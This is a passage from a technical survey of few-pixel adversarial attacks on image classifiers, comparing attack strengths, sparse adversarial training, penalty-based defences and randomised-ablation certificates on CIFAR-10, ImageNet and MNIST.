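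On the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, sAA was a stronger attack than GRS, lowering robust accuracy to 4.7% compared with 6.4%. Across the 13 CIFAR-10 tests and five ImageNet tests with 50 pixels, however, GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in eight, and in 17 it was either stronger or within one point. On CIFAR-10 it also ran about four to five times as fast as the three members of sAA.

Resistance to dense attacks helps much more when the attacker can change fewer pixels. An earlier version of GRS, about equally strong on CIFAR-10, produced these figures:

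| Trained against | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks (PreAct ResNet-18) | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| ℓ2 attacks (ResNet-18) | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| Sparse attacks (sAT) | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 19.7% |

Changing an even smaller share of the pixels is enough to fool classifiers on ImageNet, whose images had 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels in these tests. The table shows robust accuracy under GRS on 1,000 images.

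| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞-trained | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained (Salman and colleagues) | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained (Wong and colleagues) | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12, ℓ∞-trained | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of the image. On a different sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, Shirian and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 76.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 73.1% for an ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S12. Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave the ResNets little or no protection. The XCiT transformer resisted much better, but it differs from the ResNets in architecture and training recipe, and either or both could explain its advantage.

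### How far weak attacks overstate robustness

The sTRADES network shows how much the attack matters. All the attacks in this table could change 20 pixels:

| Attack | Robust accuracy of sTRADES |
|---|---|
| σ-zero | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | 85.1% |
| sPGD, adjusting the chosen pixels only | 84.0% |
| GreedyPixel | 83.3% |
| sPGD, adjusting all pixels | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 61.4% |
| sAA | 61.3% |
| GRS | 58.0% |

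The network's clean accuracy is 89.8%, so a developer who tested it only with σ-zero would conclude that changing 20 pixels has almost no effect. σ-zero uses the gradient to minimise a smooth substitute for the number of changed values. PGD₀ takes a gradient step on the whole image and then discards all but k pixel changes. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels only once, by their gradient on the clean image. Like sPGD, all three depend on a gradient that is misleading for this network. Sparse-RS, which doesn't use the gradient, does much better. The success of GRS is harder to explain, since none of the measurements on single swaps suggested that the gradient would help here.

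A longer search finds still more failures. With 23,000 steps instead of 10,000, the earlier version of GRS lowered the figure to 55.3%.

Even this figure is too high. Zhong and Liu also attacked the sTRADES network by changing two patches of 3 × 3 pixels, using versions of sPGD and Sparse-RS adapted to patches, and its robust accuracy fell to 46.7%. Two such patches contain at most 18 pixels, so these attacks also obey the 20-pixel limit. Zhong and Liu treat the result as a failure to resist an unfamiliar kind of attack, but it also means that the searches for individual pixels missed many successful changes. They probably missed them because solid blocks make up a tiny part of the search space, and swapping one or a few pixels at a time rarely produces one.

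The discrepancy is far larger on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. A network that Zhong and Liu trained with sAT kept an accuracy of 61.2% when sAA could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the attack changed two patches of 10 × 10 pixels, which also contain at most 200 pixels. The network's accuracy under the strongest possible 200-pixel attack is therefore at most 10.0%.

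Some earlier defences looked robust only because researchers tested them with the attack used in training. A network that Zhong and Liu trained on PGD₀ attacks with the TRADES method had a robust accuracy of 61.1% against PGD₀ but 4.5% against sAA.

### Training on sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu train their networks on attacked images. For each batch, they run sPGD for 20 steps against the current network, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to be fast because it runs for every batch. Sparse-RS is too slow because the attacks it finds in 20 steps are too weak to be useful in training.

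Three changes adapt sPGD to training. The attack may change 120 pixels, six times as many as in the test, which makes the network more robust. Each batch uses one of the two versions of sPGD, chosen at random, so that the network trains against both without extra computation. The attack also restarts after ten unchanged steps instead of three, because frequent restarts would waste steps in a short search.

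Sparse training does not always reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, the sAT network classified 86.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary network. On a set of German traffic signs, both networks had a clean accuracy of over 99%. After sAA changed up to 600 pixels, accuracy fell to 0.3% for the ordinary network and 85.4% for the sAT network. The ImageNet-100 patch results are a reason to treat the 85.4% as an upper limit.

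### Why one-step training collapses

Most of the training time goes into the 20-step attack, so a one-step attack would make training much faster. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that cutting the number of steps alone greatly reduces robust accuracy. Under sAA with 20 pixels, it fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

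The collapse of sAT is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. One of the collapsed networks correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but none of those altered by sAA.

The same problem occurs with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation for sparse attacks by shrinking the one-step changes to between 10% and 80% of their full size. The network's accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so size was not the main problem. The changes found by sAA were also far from the one-step changes. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack picks poor pixel locations, so the network never learns to resist changes to the pixels that matter.

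Letting the training attack change more pixels makes it more likely to include the important ones, but also makes training unstable. When the training attack could change up to 120 pixels, one-step sAT produced a network with 32.5% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was still zero.

Sparse attacks also make the training loss uneven. A tiny adjustment to the weights can change which pixels are the worst ones to attack, so the attacked image, and with it the direction of the next adjustment, may change abruptly. The possible jump is large. Under the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets, two attacks on the same image can differ by the following amounts, measured as the length (ℓ2) of the difference:

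| Training budget | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Sparse, 120 pixels (360 colour values) | 26.8 |
| ℓ1, total change of 24 | 6.9 |
| ℓ∞, up to 8/255 per value | 3.5 |
| ℓ2, length of 0.5 | 1 |

Zhong and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss can change more abruptly as this difference grows. They measured a more uneven loss for a sparse attack on a single pixel than for the other attacks at their usual budgets.

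### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues used two remedies. The first replaces hard labels, which assign an image entirely to one class, with soft labels that divide the probability among several classes. They obtained the soft labels from a running average of the network's earlier predictions. The second trains on a weighted mixture of the clean loss and the attacked loss, so that a jump in the attacked image affects only part of the total. sTRADES already contains a form of both. Zhong and colleagues also added random noise to the training images, which may partly compensate for poor pixel locations by altering more pixels.

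The table shows robust accuracy under sAA after one-step training:

| Method | Alone | With soft labels from earlier predictions | With these labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Mixed clean and attacked loss | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

Soft labels prevented the collapse on their own, but mixing the losses did not. The best combination reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training, compared with 65.5% after 5 hours and 22 minutes for 20-step sTRADES with the same additions. However, the best combination's clean accuracy was 82.5%, about seven points below that of the plain 20-step sTRADES network.

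Smoothing also made the gradient a better guide for attacks. Under the stronger version of sPGD, the plain 20-step sTRADES network scored 81.7%, 20 points above its sAA result. For the smoothed one-step network, the gap was about four points. Zhong and colleagues tested these networks only against changes to individual pixels. GRS or a patch attack might find more failures, so the networks may still be weaker than the 63.0% result suggests.

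### How concentrated are successful changes under a sum budget?

Attacks that limit the sum of the changes to an image (ℓ1) can alter more values than that limit suggests. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) examines these attacks when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Even if the network were linear near the image, an attacker allowed a total change of 12 would push the most influential value to the end of its range and have to make the remaining changes to other values. For a random image, the best step changes more than 24 values on average.

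Croce and Hein also found that earlier attacks had overstated ℓ1 robustness, partly because they handled the limit on each input value badly. Suppose the changes can total at most 1, no value can exceed 1, and two values start at 0.9 and 0.5. An attack step would raise them by 2 and 0.4. The earlier methods first reduce these increases to fit the total budget, which leaves 1 for the first value and nothing for the second. They then cut the first increase to 0.1 to keep that value within its limit. Applying both limits together allows increases of 0.1 and 0.4, five times as much change in total.

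Shirian and colleagues found that ℓ1 attacks on ordinary networks can succeed without large changes to single values. Even at the same total change, the changes can be spread over many values. For one attack on a CIFAR-10 network, limiting the size of each change reduced the median largest change from 0.31 to 0.06 of the full range and raised the effective number of changed values from 37 to 90. On an ImageNet network, the effective number rose from 215 to about 1,770.

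The search for an attack has to limit the size of the changes from the start. When Shirian and colleagues trimmed the large changes from finished attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, two attacks succeeded 46.7% and 3.8% of the time. When they applied the same limit during the search, both succeeded about 92% of the time.

Robust networks gave mixed results. Against an ℓ1-trained network, one attack kept 97% of its success when changes were limited to 32/255. Against ℓ∞-trained XCiT networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the same attack lost more than 5% of its success even when the limit was 64/255. This makes sense if training on small changes forces an attacker to make larger ones. A second attack on the ImageNet network appeared not to need large changes, but this is weaker evidence because it succeeded on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for the first.

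Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2. An ℓp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. They found the best compromise between sparse and smooth changes at values of p from 1.3 to 1.5, although the best value depended on the network and the data. They measured sparsity in ways that give little weight to tiny changes, which they consider imperceptible, so the result does not necessarily carry over to attacks limited by the number of features they change.

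### Robustness to one attack transfers poorly to another

Training against ℓ1 attacks transfers to few-pixel attacks better than training against other dense or nearly dense ones. Under sAA with 20 pixels, Zhong and Liu measured the following ranges on CIFAR-10:

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
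| ℓ1 attacks | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Sparse attacks (sAT and sTRADES) | 84.5–89.8% | 36.2–61.7% |

The order in the table broadly matches the linear theory, in which protection against a sum budget limits the largest weights and protection against an ℓ∞ attack does not. The theory also suggests that training against ℓ∞ attacks can make a classifier easier to fool with a few changes, but on CIFAR-10 an ℓ∞-trained network kept 22.5% accuracy after ten changed pixels, while an ordinary one kept 0.1%. The networks differ in architecture and training data, so the attacks used in training may not explain all the differences in accuracy.

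Robustness transfers poorly even between two kinds of sparse attack. When the attacker could change one 5 × 5 patch, the sTRADES network trained on scattered pixels kept 26.7% accuracy, while a network trained on such patches kept 55.9%. With two 10 × 10 patches on ImageNet-100, accuracy was 10.0% after training on scattered pixels and 35.8% after training on patches. A developer who expects stickers on road signs should therefore train and test with patches, even if the network already resists scattered pixels.

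## Do penalties protect deep networks against few-pixel attacks?

Penalties alone probably give deep networks little protection against few-pixel attacks. Penalties on weights, activations and gradients mainly limit the effect of small changes, and researchers have tested most of them only against dense attacks. TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output, helps, but only if training includes a strong few-pixel attack.

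### The gradient in place of the weights

In a deep network, the gradient of the margin takes the place of a linear classifier's weights, but it differs from image to image. If g is the gradient at an image and δ is a small change, then

margin after the change ≈ margin + g·δ.

This formula also predicts the worst few-pixel attack. Take a grey pixel with brightness x, between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If its gradient is positive, the attacker does best by making the pixel black, and the predicted fall in the margin is gx. If the gradient is negative, he makes the pixel white, and the predicted fall is |g|(1 − x). For a colour pixel, the predicted fall is the sum over its three colour values. Since the predicted falls of different pixels add up, an attacker who may change k pixels picks the k largest:

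predicted fall = Φ₍₁₎ + Φ₍₂₎ + … + Φ₍ₖ₎,

where Φ₍₁₎ is the largest fall from a single pixel, Φ₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. This sum is the counterpart of the top-k norm, except that it accounts for how far each pixel can still move. Three pixels with gradients of 4, −3 and 1 and brightnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have predicted falls of 0.8, 1.5 and 0.9. The best two changes lower the margin by 2.4. They leave out the pixel with the steepest gradient because it is already nearly black.

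For a deep network, this prediction can fail badly when a pixel turns fully black or white. Many networks consist of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, so the margin can bend sharply as a pixel changes. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the margin is 1, and the attacker makes the pixel white:

| How the margin changes as the pixel brightens | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
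|---|---|---|
| Flat up to 0.6, then falls at a rate of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Falls at a rate of 10 up to 0.55, then flat | 5 | 0.5 |

Changing the pixel changes the label in the first case, where the gradient is zero, but not in the second, where the gradient is steep.

On robust CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient was a poor guide to the effect of adding a pixel to an attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the same for an ordinary network and for ImageNet:

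| Networks | Correlation between predicted and actual change |
|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 |
| sTRADES | −0.13 |
| sAT | −0.29 |
| Five ImageNet networks | −0.21 to 0.04 |

The predictions were no more reliable for the pixels with the largest predicted effects. On one robust ImageNet network, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.053. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the top pixels did lower the margin, but by less than a sixth of the predicted amount.

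Adding the effects of different pixels caused much less error. When the attack swapped one pixel for another, the actual change closely matched the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. The formula therefore fails mainly because it misestimates the effects of single pixels, at least when the attack makes one swap at a time.

To guarantee resistance, the gradient must thus stay small at every image the attacker can reach, not just at the training images. If its ℓ2 length never exceeds L, changing k colour pixels lowers the margin by at most L√(3k), since each of the 3k values changes by at most 1. For 20 pixels, √(3k) is 7.7, about 15 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A limit on L that just guarantees resistance to the usual ℓ2 attacks is therefore about 15 times too loose to guarantee resistance to 20 changed pixels.

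### Weight decay

Weight decay, an ℓ2 penalty on all the weights in a network, limits L only indirectly. For networks made of simple layers, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* gives a standard upper bound on L, which is the product of the lengths of the layers' weights, with each layer's weights treated as one vector. Weight decay lowers this bound, but in a 14-layer network where every length was 5, the bound would still be about 6 billion. The true L may be far smaller, but the penalty gives no useful guarantee.

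In the same paper, Guo and colleagues remark that weight decay does not really help against adversarial attacks, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it themselves. Image classifiers are commonly trained with weight decay, and ordinary networks still fail when a few pixels are changed, which suggests that weight decay does little at its usual strength. An experiment that varied only the weight decay and measured resistance to few-pixel attacks would be better evidence.

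### Sparse weights and activations

An ℓ1 penalty on the weights limits how far a layer's outputs can move when every input changes slightly, so it suits dense attacks. In experiments in *Absum* (2019), this penalty made convolutional networks more accurate under an attack that adds a wave pattern to the whole image. Once the penalty passed a certain strength, accuracy fell sharply because the network could no longer fit the data.

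The paper therefore proposes a weaker penalty, on the absolute value of the sum of a filter's weights. This penalty does not limit how much changing a single pixel can affect the filter's output. For example, a filter with weights of 3 and −3 has a penalty of zero. If an attack brightens both of its pixels equally, the effects cancel, but if it brightens only one, the output changes by three times as much as the pixel.

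Pruning removes weights outright. Guo and colleagues repeatedly set the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retrained the network. In linear classifiers, pruning improved resistance to ℓ∞ attacks but not to ℓ2 attacks. In deep networks, it improved resistance to both until too few weights remained. They found the same pattern when they put an ℓ1 penalty on the activations (the outputs of the units inside the network). The table shows the results for a small network on MNIST digits.

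| Activations equal to zero | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack | Average ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (no penalty) | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |

Accuracy without an attack barely changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the damage from too strong a penalty. In another test, a network with 99% of its weights removed was easier to fool with both kinds of attack than the original network.

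Guo and colleagues explain the benefit by proving that an upper bound on the network's sensitivity falls as more weights become zero. The proof assumes that the zeros fall at random, but real pruning removes the smallest weights and keeps the largest, and a single pixel is likely to have the most influence through those large weights. Guo and colleagues also cite two experimental studies of pruning that reached opposite conclusions about robustness. Their own experiments used only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so they did not directly test attacks that change a few pixels.

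*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) compares ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the activations of vision transformers. When the share of zero activations was similar, the ℓ1 penalty gave notably higher accuracy on perturbed inputs. The paper's explanation is that suppressing small activations matters more than limiting large ones. That may not hold for a few-pixel attack, because one extreme pixel can produce the large activations that the ℓ1 penalty restrains least.

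### Sparse representations of the image

Another approach is to simplify the image before it reaches the classifier. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) write each image as a weighted sum of wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns, and keep only the 2% of wavelets with the largest weights. They tested this with a linear support vector machine that tells 3s from 7s, under an attack that could change every pixel by up to an eighth of its range.

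| Attack | Accuracy without the front end | Accuracy with the front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Attacker ignores the front end | 0% | 97.3% |
| Attacker accounts for the front end | 0% | 94.6% |

A dense attack spreads its effect over all the wavelets, so a front end that discards 98% of them removes most of that effect. In Marzi and colleagues' model with random classifier weights, if the attacker ignores the front end, the fraction of the damage that remains is roughly the fraction of wavelets kept. The analysis assumes the attack is too weak to change which wavelets the front end keeps.

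A few-pixel attack can easily violate that condition. Suppose the front end keeps an image's three largest coefficients, which are 5, 4 and 3, and the attacker adds a bright dot with a coefficient of 6. The front end then keeps the dot and discards the 3. The truncated classifiers of Delgosha and colleagues instead drop the most extreme values, so they can withstand large changes to a few features.

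Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises an image as weighted sums of its pixels, called components. Ordinary PCA can use every pixel in every component, whereas their sparse version kept about 5% of the weights. A small neural network then classified each image from its 100 to 200 components. On MNIST, when an attack could change every pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better on a task with two CIFAR-10 classes.

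All the attacks had ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets, and a simple calculation suggests that the benefit may not extend to sparse ones. In their formulation, the squared weights of each component add up to 1 in both versions. If a component spreads its weight evenly over the pixels it uses, then:

| Pixels used by the component | Sum of absolute weights | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 28 | 0.04 |
| 39 (5%) | 6.2 | 0.16 |

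The sum determines how far a dense attack can move the component, and the largest weight determines how far one pixel can move it. Sparsity makes the component about 4.5 times less sensitive to the dense attack and about 4.5 times more sensitive to a single pixel. The difference may be smaller in the classifier's final score, because the classifier combines many components and each pixel contributes to fewer of them when they are sparse. Only an experiment with a few-pixel attack would show which effect is stronger.

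### Penalties on the gradient

If the gradient takes the place of the weights, the obvious step is to penalise the gradient. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies the dual-norm argument to the gradient and derives an ℓ1 penalty for ℓ∞ attacks. The paper notes that this penalty encourages predictions to depend on a few important regions of an image. That is a drawback against a few-pixel attack, for the same reason that concentrated weights make a spam filter easy to evade. By analogy, the matching penalty for a few-pixel attack would be the sum of the k largest predicted falls.

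Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, compared three gradient penalties, all based on squares:

- The Jacobian penalty limits the gradients of all the class scores.
- The input-gradient penalty limits the gradient of the training loss.
- The cross-Lipschitz penalty limits the differences between the gradients of every pair of class scores.

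The Jacobian penalty was added in a second phase of training, after the network had become accurate. The next table shows the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the network, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm. The adversarial training was an early form that added attacked images to the training data.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial training | 22.4% | 1.2% |
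| Input-gradient penalty | 23.4% | 1.4% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.0% | 2.1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.2% | 3.4% |

Accuracy without an attack stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary network's. The MNIST figures for the input-gradient and cross-Lipschitz penalties come from networks trained with the penalty from the start. Adding the penalty in a second phase instead raised the figures slightly, to 24.0% and 30.0% respectively.

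Jakubovitz and Giryes also used the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the pixel that seems most influential. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty did better than adversarial training and the other two penalties, but on MNIST it did worse than the input-gradient penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest that the MNIST result arose because their penalty uses an ℓ2 norm, while JSMA limits the number of pixels changed. But the input-gradient penalty is also based on the ℓ2 norm, so the choice of norm cannot explain why it did better.

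This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of penalties under a few-pixel attack, but it is weak evidence. JSMA changed one pixel per step for 80 steps on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, so it could change about a tenth of an MNIST image and a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image. It also chooses pixels using the gradients that the penalties shrink. A penalty may therefore stop JSMA from finding the most damaging pixels without making changes to those pixels harmless. A search that doesn't need gradients, such as Sparse-RS, would be a fairer test.

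*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) acknowledges that combining a Jacobian penalty with an input-gradient penalty constrains the network only very close to the training examples. For example, a pixel that affects the output only once its brightness reaches 0.6 adds nothing to either penalty in a training example where its brightness is 0.5.

### TRADES

TRADES avoids this problem by penalising the change in the network's output over the whole distance that the attack moves the image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2019. For an image x with label y, it minimises

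loss(x, y) + β × max KL(p(x), p(x′)),

where p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, x′ ranges over all the images the attacker can reach, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. It equals the sum over the classes of p log(p/p′), where p and p′ are a class's probabilities before and after the attack.

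Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the only other class 0.1, and the worst attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6, the total is about 1.5, and most of it comes from the penalty even though the predicted label is still correct. Training therefore favours a network whose output hardly changes under attack.

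The formula works with any budget, so for a few-pixel attack x′ can range over all images that differ from x in at most k pixels. sTRADES uses this idea, and it withstood 20 changed pixels much better than sAT.

No training procedure can check every possible x′, so the penalty depends on the attack used to search for the maximum. For example, the TRADES network that Zhong and Liu trained with the weaker PGD₀ attack failed almost completely under sAA. TRADES is therefore as much a form of adversarial training as a penalty, and its success against few-pixel attacks is no evidence that weight or gradient penalties would work without an attack during training.

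### Implicit bias

A training algorithm can favour certain weights even when the loss contains no penalty. Researchers call this implicit bias. A linear classifier trained on one example with features 1 and 0.8 shows how this bias arises. Training starts with both weights at zero and stops when the score reaches 2.

| Algorithm | What each step does | Final weights | Norm it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
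| Coordinate descent | changes only the weight with the largest gradient | (2, 0) | ℓ1 |
| Gradient descent | changes each weight in proportion to its gradient | (1.22, 0.98) | ℓ2 |
| Sign descent | changes every weight by the same amount | (1.11, 1.11) | ℓ∞ |

These are the same weights that the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ penalties would choose.

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024), Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues proved a general version for adversarial training of linear classifiers. They assume that some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack, that the loss is exponential and that the training steps are tiny. The weights then approach the direction with the smallest norm among those that withstand the attack, and the training algorithm determines which norm. The theorem covers attacks with a sum budget, for which sign descent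 would be the matching choice. As the attacks in training get stronger, the algorithm matters less, and at the largest budget that the training data allow, all the algorithms find the same solution.

The structure of the model also affects which norm is kept small. Tsilivis and colleagues studied linear classifiers that store each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v². These can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model, but gradient descent favours a small ℓ1 norm of the weights instead of a small ℓ2 norm. For example, u = 2 and v = 0 give a weight of 4, and the squares of u and v also add up to 4, so a sum of squares over the stored numbers is a sum of absolute values over the weights. Ordinary weight decay on the stored numbers would act as an ℓ1 penalty on the weights for the same reason. A developer therefore can't tell from the penalty on a network's internal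 weights alone which norm it imposes on the influence of the pixels.

In simulations with linear models, the algorithms did about equally well on new data without an attacker. Under dense attacks with few training examples, accuracy fell between training and test data by over 20 percentage points more with gradient descent than with coordinate descent. On MNIST 2s and 7s, a network with one hidden layer was about four percentage points more accurate under dense attacks when trained with sign descent than with gradient descent, although both versions withstood every attack on the training images. For convolutional networks, however, gradient descent did better. All these experiments used ℓ∞ attacks, so they don't show which algorithm is best against few-pixel attacks.

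### A fair comparison of penalties

A better experiment would train the same network on CIFAR-10 with one penalty at a time: weight decay, ℓ1 on the weights, ℓ1 on the activations, the Jacobian penalty, ℓ1 on the gradient, and the sum of the k largest predicted falls. For comparison, it would also train one network with no penalty and another with sTRADES. Researchers would need to test each penalty at several strengths so that they could compare networks with the same accuracy on unaltered images. Repeating the best settings with sign descent would show whether the algorithm matters.

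The attacks should include GRS, Sparse-RS and small patches, with budgets from 1 to 20 pixels, as well as a standard dense attack. Eight kinds of training, each run at five strengths with three random starts per strength, make 120 networks. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, GRS takes roughly five minutes for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, so using it to attack all 120 networks at one budget would take about ten hours.

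If the linear theory carries over to deep networks, the penalty on the k largest predicted falls should protect better than the ℓ1 gradient penalty against few-pixel attacks and do worse against dense ones. If a penalty helps against JSMA but not against Sparse-RS, it is probably only masking the gradient. If every penalty fails but sTRADES succeeds, protection would seem to require training on the large changes themselves.

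## Can resistance to a few changes be proved?

Resistance can be proved for individual inputs when the attacker can change only a few features. For a linear classifier, the proof takes a sort and a comparison. For images, a developer can build the classifier around a vote, which lowers accuracy, or run a long computation on an ordinary network, which so far works only for small networks and a few changed pixels. For prompt filters, some proofs cover added text but not rewording.

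### Certificates and failed attacks

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, and a better search may succeed, as it did against the sTRADES network. A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's prediction, even a change that no existing attack would find. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty.

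For a linear classifier, the developer can test exactly whether an attack on k features can succeed. The test compares the margin with the sum of the k largest reductions in it that changes to single features can cause. If the margin is larger than this sum, no such attack can succeed, and if it is smaller, changing those k features is a successful attack. With several classes, the developer repeats the test for each rival class, using the predicted class's score minus the rival's as the margin.

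### Voting over random pixels

A deep network has no fixed list of falls to sort. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, got round this by changing how the network is used. Their method, randomised ablation, has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image. In each copy, keep a few pixels chosen at random and blank out the rest.
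2. Classify every copy with a network trained on images with blanked pixels.
3. Give the image the label with the most votes.

A blank has to differ from every real colour, so Levine and Feizi store a greyscale pixel as two numbers (its brightness and one minus its brightness) and a blank as two zeros.

The attacker can influence only those copies that contain a pixel he has changed. Suppose the image has 784 pixels, each copy keeps 45, and the attacker changes five. The first changed pixel is missing from a copy if it is among the 739 blanked ones, which has a probability of 739/784. If it is missing, the second is also missing with a probability of 738/783, and so on. The probability that all five are missing is

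739/784 × 738/783 × 737/782 × 736/781 × 735/780 ≈ 0.744.

The attack therefore leaves about 74% of the copies unchanged, and their votes cannot change. The other 26% contain at least one changed pixel. In the worst case, their votes all switch from the correct class to another, which lowers the correct class's share by 26 percentage points. A class whose true vote share exceeds about 76% thus keeps its majority. As with truncation, this holds however extreme the new pixel values are.

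| Pixels changed | Copies with a changed pixel | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 75.6% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | impossible |

The winning class can stay ahead without a majority when the other votes are divided among many classes, so Levine and Feizi also give a condition based on the runner-up. An attack that changes five features can take at most 26 percentage points from the winner and give at most 26 to a rival, so a lead of 52 points is enough. For example, a class with 60% of the votes is safe if no other class has more than 8%.

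Nobody can classify every possible copy of an image, because there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels. Levine and Feizi instead used 1,000 random copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share with 95% confidence. If the classifier assigns 7,700 of the 10,000 copies to that class, its true share is at least 76.3% at that confidence, which is enough to certify the image against five changed pixels. With 7,600 copies, the lower limit is 75.3%, which is too low.

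The guarantee is therefore statistical, with up to a 5% risk that the estimate behind a certificate is too high. Stricter sampling reduces this risk, with little drawback except the extra time. When Levine and Feizi used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet did not change. The certificate also applies to the true vote, whereas the classifier in use counts votes from a sample of copies and abstains when the result is too close.

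### What the vote costs

Classifiers are less accurate when they see only a small fraction of an image's pixels. The last column of this table gives the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images had a certificate for the correct label.

| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
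| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to classify but also more likely to contain a changed pixel. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% and halved the median certificate to four pixels. Keeping only five gave 32.3% accuracy.

A high vote share requires evidence spread over the whole image, much as a linear classifier needs evenly spread weights to resist changes to a few features. If one pixel decided the label, only about 6% of the copies would contain it.

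Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise Attack, which had to change 31 pixels on a typical image. The smallest number of changes that would fool the classifier lies between the certified 8 and this 31. They cite earlier results in which the same attack needed nine changes against an ordinary network and four against one trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ℓ∞ training had helped against few-pixel attacks. The MNIST result fits the linear theory better, because in that theory protection against dense attacks can concentrate the weights.

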